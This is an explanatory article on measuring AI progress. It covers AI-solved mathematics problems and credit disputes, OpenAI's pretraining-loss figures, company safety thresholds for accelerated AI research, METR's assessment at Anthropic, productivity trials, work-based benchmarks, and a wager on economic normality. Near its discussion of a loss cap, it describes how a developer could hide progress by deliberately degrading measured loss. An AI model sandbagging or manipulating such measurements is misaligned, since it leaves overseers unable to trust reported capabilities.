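第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) reports 25 Fields medallists' argument that solving a problem is a tool and a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution usually meant that someone had found a new idea, which others then explained in talks, simplified, and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists warned that producing verdicts of "true" or "false" ever faster could skip this process and destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also objected to hasty announcements that omitted earlier researchers' work, and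 worried about students, who develop research skills by struggling with problems.

Goodhart's law could apply to mathematics as a whole. The number of solved problems has tracked understanding because people could hardly solve a hard problem without understanding it. That link would break if, for example, the Riemann hypothesis were proved in 250,000 pages and nobody could explain why it was true.

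More than 7,000 people had signed by the following week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections would age badly because standards of understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, already runs to thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb.

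The medallists' point barely weakens solved problems as evidence of what AI can do, since the theorems are true whether or not anyone learns from them. But it does mean that the number of solved problems no longer measures the health of mathematics. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines but does not predict a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and papers multiply while progress stalls. Using solved problems as a milestone may also do harm. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it, which gives researchers a reason to hide their best ideas. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protests against an October event at Caltech with $2 million in AI credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. It accuses the companies of treating research mathematics as advertising and leaving mathematicians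 to do the checking unpaid.

### Who gets the credit

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves authorship for people. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it when Columbia News published *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Companies differ in how they credit AI. According to Fortnow, OpenAI describes its October papers as the work of an unreleased internal model. In a statement that Dupré quotes, Alpöge announced the Riemann proof as a personal discovery made "working with Claude".

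When a solved problem serves as a milestone, disclosing AI's role matters more than who is listed as author. Crediting a result to a model can make the work look more autonomous than it was, which benefits the company that sells the model. But if papers named only people and did not mention AI, nobody could count AI's contributions. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), the Korean social scientist Park Han-woo reads the medallists' statement as asking for both open disclosure of automated tools and human authors who take responsibility.

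The dispute hardly affects the explanation of the surge, because people were not solving problems at this rate before they had these models, even if they deserve most of the credit for some of the 32 solutions. It does affect any claim that AI made the discoveries by itself, and a bet on problems being "solved by AI" would first need to define that phrase.

### What the surge implies outside mathematics

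Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI solving a Millennium Problem as a time to panic. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Problems in 2000, and people had solved only one by the start of 2026. The other six included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September with the help of an AI model, which led to a quarrel over credit. Aaronson has no patience with people who now say that solving a Millennium Problem was never the real test.

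The informal milestone has been met, but the people who set it never settled what effects should follow in the rest of the world. Mathematics may be a special case because its results are so easy to check. A developer can give a model millions of practice problems and grade its proofs automatically. It can also try 4,000 open problems and discard more than 3,600 failures, whereas a drug company cannot put 4,000 molecules through clinical trials to find the few hundred that work. Mathematicians had also already stated the questions precisely, while in most fields researchers have to find a good question first. If easy checking explains the surge, other fields will not see a similar one until their experiments become much faster and less expensive. Laboratories already have growing backlogs of untested ideas.

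On the other view, mathematics is where general research ability appears first. Most of the October results came without a complete Lean proof, so the model must have argued well enough in ordinary mathematical prose to convince its developers. The results span 17 areas, whereas in August Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes were on questions posed by one man, Paul Erdős. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, says the systems already produce beautiful new ideas that go well beyond calculation or arguments a strong researcher would already understand.

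The surge in solved problems is partial evidence of general ability. Applying a technique from one field to a distant one, as with Sauer's trick, is useful in any science and doesn't depend on Lean. But the speed of the surge depends on knowing immediately which ideas worked. A better test of general ability would be the share of AI's hypotheses that survive experiments, compared with experts' hypotheses on the same questions.

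Practical benefits will lag in any case. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct use for any of the October results, which include an algorithm that speeds up a common signal-processing calculation by only a tiny margin. Aaronson expects uses to follow if people come to understand the ideas. The medallists' worry therefore applies here too, because engineers can do less with a proof that nobody can understand.

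### A benchmark made of unsolved problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is partly a benchmark and partly an outcome milestone. It consists of questions that professional mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, whereas the original FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level questions with known answers. Epoch rates how notable each problem is, offers easier "warm-up" versions for testing models, and keeps a live scoreboard.

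A list of unsolved problems resembles a benchmark in that someone outside the AI companies chooses the problems and records the results. But a correct answer is also new mathematics, which would matter even without the benchmark. Answers cannot leak into the training data because nobody has them. The usual objection to teaching to the test mostly does not apply, because a laboratory that trains for this test and passes has still solved an open problem.

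Each problem can fairly test models only until a solution is published, because a later model may reproduce the published answer. A record of solved problems can therefore show when each one was solved, but it can't fairly compare two models on the same problem. The cost of the attempt is also unknown unless the company discloses it.

Epoch can refill its list by inviting mathematicians to propose new problems, which djbinder cannot do. But nobody can say how long mathematicians would have needed to solve a newly proposed problem without AI, whereas their past pace on the most famous problems is known.

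## The speed of AI research itself

Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a better way of training models improves the next AI system at almost everything, including AI research. Some researchers therefore treat the pace of AI progress as the outcome to watch, because faster progress could produce systems that speed it up further, a loop called recursive self-improvement. The lag between a new model and its effect on AI research is also short, since AI companies are the first to use their own models and can measure a new one within weeks of training it.

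Even if AI does all the research at a laboratory, progress may not accelerate. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of the AI's software lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the larger workforce finishes it in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take 4.5 and 3.4 months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit within 24 months, so something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, would have to end the sequence. If every doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, the doublings take six months, nine, then 13.5, and progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

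### Pretraining loss and algorithmic efficiency

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks such as writing code, and developers reward the attempts that succeed. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage.

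*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability the model gave to each correct next token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. If the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the last three words, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3, or 0.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens.

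Algorithmic efficiency, the other common measure of research progress, tracks how much computation developers need to reach a given level of performance. A method that needs half as much has a "compute multiplier" of two. "Effective compute" is the computation actually used multiplied by all such gains. A company can raise it by buying chips or by finding better methods, and AI research mainly speeds up the latter.

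In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of publicly known methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025 to measure where research ideas had helped. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 44-fold, or nearly a doubling every year. Patel and Han caution that data may matter less for large models, and that the main value of better designs was probably to make very large training runs possible.

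The measured efficiency gain from a new method also depends on the scale of the test. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run and four times in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who tested it only on small models would conclude that it barely helped.

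### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should use this measure to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The levels below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns follow from them:

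| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Nobody could have deduced the models' mathematical ability from their loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

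METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

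OpenAI's line became steeper, whereas scaling laws imply that it should flatten if effective compute grows steadily. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in computation, data and model size, as the programming podcast CoRecursive explains. In their experiments, ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. At that rate, a model with a loss of 0.90 would reach 0.80 with ten times the effective compute, 0.71 with a hundred times and 0.64 with a thousand times, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller fall.

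By the same arithmetic, if OpenAI's effective compute had grown tenfold a year in the earlier period, loss should have fallen by roughly 0.1 a year, but it fell by only about 0.02. The comparison is rough, because Kaplan and colleagues measured ordinary web text rather than OpenAI's code, but it suggests that part of the "acceleration" is a recovery from an unusually slow start.

### What could explain the break

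The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI was recovering from earlier problems. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied ideas its staff had accumulated, and used computing power it couldn't use before. This would produce a sudden steep fall even if AI had contributed nothing, and the fall should slow down once the backlog runs out.

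The break could also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens leave a model with fewer predictions to make, but each is harder, so its average loss changes even if it understands the text equally well. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for this.

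Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found little sign of this in 19 open-weight models, whose losses on web text, code and other material moved closely together. OpenAI's training data might still differ from theirs.

Other measures of OpenAI's progress do not show the same break. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number, has kept to its earlier trend. In early December, METR researchers suggested as a possible explanation that models differ in how well they use the long chains of reasoning they write before answering. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that this is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly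 than its usual reports.

Loss misses much of the progress in AI capabilities. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A milestone based on loss would have shown stagnation while AI learned to reason. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Their losses were about the same, but o3's capability score was 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates that among downloadable models with equal loss, ECI scores still rise by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best downloadable models improve overall.

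### Algorithms and computation at Anthropic

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), now the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation their training used.

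If Kaplan is right, the size of a training run is a poor indicator of what a model can do, and the speed of research matters more. But Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas. A company could use most of its computing power for thousands of experiments and then train its best model on a modest number of chips. The size of the final run would not reflect the computing power used for the discoveries behind it.

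The distinction also affects how much AI can speed up AI research. Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks automated researchers could have made many of the past improvements in data, because they would only have needed to train models on different selections of data and compare the results. Such ideas can be tested quickly, as a proof can in Lean, though the tests take up chips.

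### Thresholds in company safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic promise stronger precautions once AI speeds up their own research enough. These thresholds are outcome milestones because they compare the current pace of progress with an earlier one.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in July 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as two conditions:

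- Anthropic observes, or expects, capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's work on AI research, and not faster growth in computation or other inputs.

In 2025 the policy's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, a capability the company could try to test for.

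The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a lower and a higher threshold. A model meets the lower one if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It meets the higher one if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, which would have to take four weeks instead of about 20. A twofold acceleration would therefore meet Anthropic's first condition but fall far short of OpenAI's higher threshold.

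OpenAI's published safety reports from 2025 relied mainly on tests, such as whether a model could reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own engineers. Anthropic also estimates the pace of AI progress, using an internal version of the ECI that includes its unreleased models. Its estimates have risen quickly. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in a later report for a Haiku model.

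Pachocki has proposed a different kind of threshold. Companies would agree on levels of loss and not go beyond each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that this would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if the results for downloadable models also hold for the leading companies.

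### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. Their central estimate was that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

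Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate, from the internal index, of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Anthropic's threshold of two is in the middle of this range. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra speed, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Cotra, who joined METR but did not work on the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

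The choice of baseline is open to dispute. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when companies started building reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration was at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar one only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same change in training methods, made a year or so later. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not yet good enough to have caused it.

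This is a serious objection to reading the benchmark trend as evidence of AI's help. A change of method would also explain why one measure has shown no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a steady trend on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the late 2025 acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration.

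Cotra also works out how much AI must be helping if the estimate is right. Effective compute grows through better methods and larger training runs. If each contributes one unit of growth a year, the total is two units. Doubling that to four while training runs still contribute one requires three units from methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. If methods already contributed two-thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

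Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and multiply together, so doubling only one raises output by the square root of two. Without extra chips, researchers' work must therefore rise four- to ninefold for methods to improve two to three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find when people find them faster, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' work about tenfold. Employees at Anthropic informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

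### Felt and measured speed

Self-reports of this sort have been badly wrong before. In July 2025 Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR published a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large, well-known software projects, and collected 246 real tasks from them. They then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

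Developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they spent time checking and correcting its suggestions.

The result of METR's first trial is out of date as a measure of AI because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker. METR began a second trial in August 2025. Developers returning from the first trial were about 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the sample probably lacked the tasks on which AI helped most. METR published the results in February 2026 and said it would change the design.

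The gap between felt and measured speed matters for Anthropic's figure of 12 because developers can easily see how quickly code appears but struggle to estimate how long the same job would have taken without help. Records of what people produced are better evidence, but they also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a METR research note that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. The estimated gain is well below eightfold because people write more code when it becomes easier, including code they would once have thought not worth writing.

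If coding makes up a third of the value of research work and combines with the rest in the way Cotra assumes, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output (8^(1/3) = 2). Reaching a factor of ten or 12 would require other kinds of help, such as designing and running experiments, and no randomised trial has measured the effect of those inside an AI company. The evidence therefore supports some acceleration from AI much better than it supports any particular number. Solved problems in mathematics do at least show that unreleased models can do research of a very high standard.

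### Who holds the figures

AI companies have nearly all the data and decide what to release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR took no payment and kept the right to say where the redactions were and whether its findings depended on them. Readers cannot repeat METR's analysis, so they have to decide whether to trust its judgement.

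OpenAI's loss figures raise the same difficulty, because the test text is OpenAI's own code and outsiders cannot run the measurement. Pachocki wrote that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, which makes it less likely that the figures are mere advertising. Still, OpenAI might not have published them if the line had stayed flat.

Companies also have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic's remark about its threshold appeared in the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, where a warning that its AI is dramatically accelerating research is also a selling point. But crossing a threshold creates obligations and invites regulation, which is a reason to choose a high baseline or wait for more data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*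 (2026), METR staff agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A limit on loss would give companies a reason to manipulate their models' measured loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. A company could hide progress more subtly, for instance by training a model badly on the kind of text in the test. To prevent this, an outside body would have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the test on the finished model.

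A few measures are already public, including the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on the same eight chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three in 2025. Anyone can rerun a record attempt and see from the code which idea saved the time. In April 2026 METR used the contest to separate the contributions of people from those of AI agents. The model is tiny, however, so the contest could miss methods that help only in very large training runs, which only the companies can afford.

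## Weighing outcomes together with benchmarks

A company can measure a new model's loss within weeks of training it, while a fall in cancer deaths takes years to appear. Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how far each kind of evidence should change a belief, by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some company has AI able to do most office work. An indicator that responds quickly, such as a well-made test, would be positive 60 per cent of the time if such AI exists and 2 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Of 1,000 worlds that match everything the observer knows, 300 have the AI, and the test is positive in 180 of those. In the other 700, the test is wrongly positive in 14. Of the 194 worlds with a positive result, 180 have the AI, so the observer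 should now be 93 per cent sure. If the test is negative, 120 of the remaining 806 worlds have the AI, and the chance falls to 15 per cent.

A slow indicator, such as a jump in economic growth, might have a 5 per cent chance of appearing within two years if transformative AI exists and a 0.5 per cent chance if it doesn't. A jump would be strong evidence that the AI exists. But growth probably won't jump either way, and two years without a jump would lower the probability that the AI exists only from 30 to 29 per cent.

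| Indicator (invented figures) | Seen if the AI exists | Seen if it doesn't | Chance after seeing it | Chance after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt test | 60% | 2% | 93% | 15% |
| Growth jump within 2 years | 5% | 0.5% | 81% | 29% |
| Growth jump within 15 years | 80% | 4% | 90% | 8% |

Two years of ordinary growth is almost no evidence that AI is weak. Fifteen years of it, however, would cut the chance of a transformation to 8 per cent, so people who expect one can't blame a lag indefinitely. They should state in advance the year by which they would change their minds.

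The false positive rate matters most for the prompt test. If developers train for it and weak systems pass 20 per cent of the time instead of 2, a positive result raises the chance only to 56 per cent. A second test helps only if it can fail for different reasons. Two independent positives at the original rates would raise the chance to 99.7 per cent, but if the second test were nearly a copy of the first, the chance would stay at about 93 per cent. This is a reason to look for measures between benchmarks and national statistics.

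### Tests made from paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use work from real jobs. For GDPval, OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the field ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. For the Remote Labor Index, researchers bought 240 finished projects from freelancers on Upwork and asked AI agents to redo them from the same brief and files, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

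| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time for a person | about 7 hours on average | 11.5 hours (median) |
| Typical work | documents, spreadsheets, presentations | also 3D models, video, audio, architectural plans |
| A model succeeds if | an expert rates its work as good as a professional's, or better | a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
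| GPT-5.5's success rate | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The same model therefore looks like a professional on one test and nearly useless on the other. The GDPval figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. GDPval tasks have clear instructions and result in an office document, which suits language models. Many Upwork projects require an agent to operate specialist software and notice when the result looks wrong. When asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking one with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and malformed.

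Scores on the Remote Labor Index are rising fast from a low base. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, and stronger models have come out since. Some of the rise came from changes to how the agents were run. The researchers raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it improves.

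On this index, AI's success rate does not fall as jobs take humans longer, so a job's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Current systems still fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet a model can finish hours of coding work in minutes. Predicting that AI will soon do two-day tasks because it can do two-hour tasks may work for software, but it fails for freelance work in general.

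Human judges make such tests slow and expensive, but cheaper AI judges can be inaccurate. The researchers' AI judge credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9 per cent of projects, almost three times the figure from human judges, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* also relies on AI judges. It compares models' work with each other's and rates the models on the scale used for chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 is first at 1,866, and by the standard formula it should beat a model rated 1,600 about 82 per cent of the time. Such a scale has no maximum score, but it doesn't show how close either model's work is to a person's.

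Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would leave out much freelance work, because the index excludes projects that need conversations with the client, physical work or months of follow-up. Such gaps persist after exam-style tests stop being useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests routine work across several business programs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1 per cent on AutomationBench.

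### Evidence from use

Usage data show whether people hand work to a model outside a test. On the Upwork marketplace, such data can be compared directly with a benchmark. The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI could redo past projects, while OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, looks at what clients order now. It finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Clients may be paying people to do more with AI while buying less of some work that AI can do. OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns fees from freelancers, so both had reason to welcome a finding that AI creates paid work.

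Trends in AI use are also hard to interpret because surveys define use differently. Both someone who opens a chatbot once a month and someone who delegates half their job to it can count as users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) finds that people's reported use has generally risen, but some recent workplace surveys show a reversal.

Randomised trials show whether an AI tool caused an outcome better than any usage survey can, because participants get the tool at random. Three trials of AI tutors that were reported in 2026 had conflicting results.

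In Sierra Leone, teachers led students in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reported that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most.

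In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 Tennessee middle schools where students used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with a built-in AI tutor. They found small gains, similar to those from the site without the tutor. The students seldom used the tutor.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move the median student down to about the 36th percentile.

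A model's benchmark scores could not have predicted these results. The trials involved different products, ages and subjects, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that deployment made the difference. The Tennessee result is the easiest to interpret, because a tutor can't teach students who don't open it. If the tutor raised scores by 0.26 among users and one student in ten used it, the average gain would be 0.026, which few trials could detect. A very capable model can therefore have disappointing results. Such results still count against forecasts of better-educated children, since getting students to use a tutor well may be harder than building one.

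### Baskets of indicators

No single measure is both quick and reliable, so some people track many. The Stanford lab follows 12 US data series for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, it judged that seven showed no evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

The evidence ratings need careful interpretation. The share of income that goes to owners of capital counts as strong evidence because it keeps rising and would approach 100 per cent in an AI-driven explosion, but the rise began long before modern AI. Computing equipment's share of business equipment counts as mild evidence, although it has only returned to its level of the early 2000s, when the internet boom drove it up. In the calculation, both series have a high false positive rate because they can move even if AI isn't transforming the economy. The lab sees no decisive evidence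 of transformation.

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer turned a basket into a wager. He offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the economy would stay "normal" until 14 February 2029, according to precariatmusings, in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. A passage quoted by Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gives his reason for using economic statistics, which is that nobody has defined AGI scientifically and so people can keep moving the goalposts. He would win only if all 17 of these conditions held, as listed in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*:

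| Area | What must be true, compared with February 2026 where relevant |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 in the labour force; no occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Output | Real GDP between 30% lower and 35% higher; productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
| Prices and shares | S&P 500 between 60% lower and 225% higher; average inflation between −2% and 18% a year |
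| Big companies | Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35%; five largest firms at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| Office work | Professional and business services jobs down at most 35%; jobs for developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down at most 45% in total; real median pay in computing down at most 60%; graduates' pay premium at least 30% |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 is one person having everything) below 0.60; top 1% get under 35% of income; top 0.1% hold under 30% of wealth; median household income down at most 40% relative to the mean |

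The ranges are very wide. Growth of 10 per cent a year, Nadella's sign of AGI, would raise GDP by 33 per cent in three years and still count as normal under deBoer's GDP condition. It would probably fail the productivity condition, which is tighter. A 29 per cent fall in GDP would also meet the GDP condition, although it would be deeper than the American slump of 1929 to 1933.

But Alexander would win if even one of deBoer's 17 conditions failed. If each condition had a 99 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all of them would hold only 84 per cent of the time. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put deBoer's chance of winning at 60 per cent. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, they rated the occupational category (71 per cent) and productivity (78 per cent) least likely to hold.

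Much of the risk comes from the word "category", which deBoer didn't define. American statisticians sort jobs into 23 major groups and, within them, hundreds of detailed occupations, and he could have meant either. Losing half of all office jobs in three years would be a social emergency, while losing half of translator jobs would be painful for translators and barely visible elsewhere. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, would take deBoer's side on everything except the condition about job categories, because some categories are small enough to lose half their jobs without much else changing.

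Alexander balked at the terms of deBoer's bet, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). Wide ranges keep the sceptic from losing because of events unrelated to AI, but they also let him win in a world that has changed enormously. In a discussion on Kling's site, one participant reported struggling to find thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would not cross.

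### Panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), that forecasts many outcomes. It surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. About a year later, OpenAI solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, with the help of an AI model.

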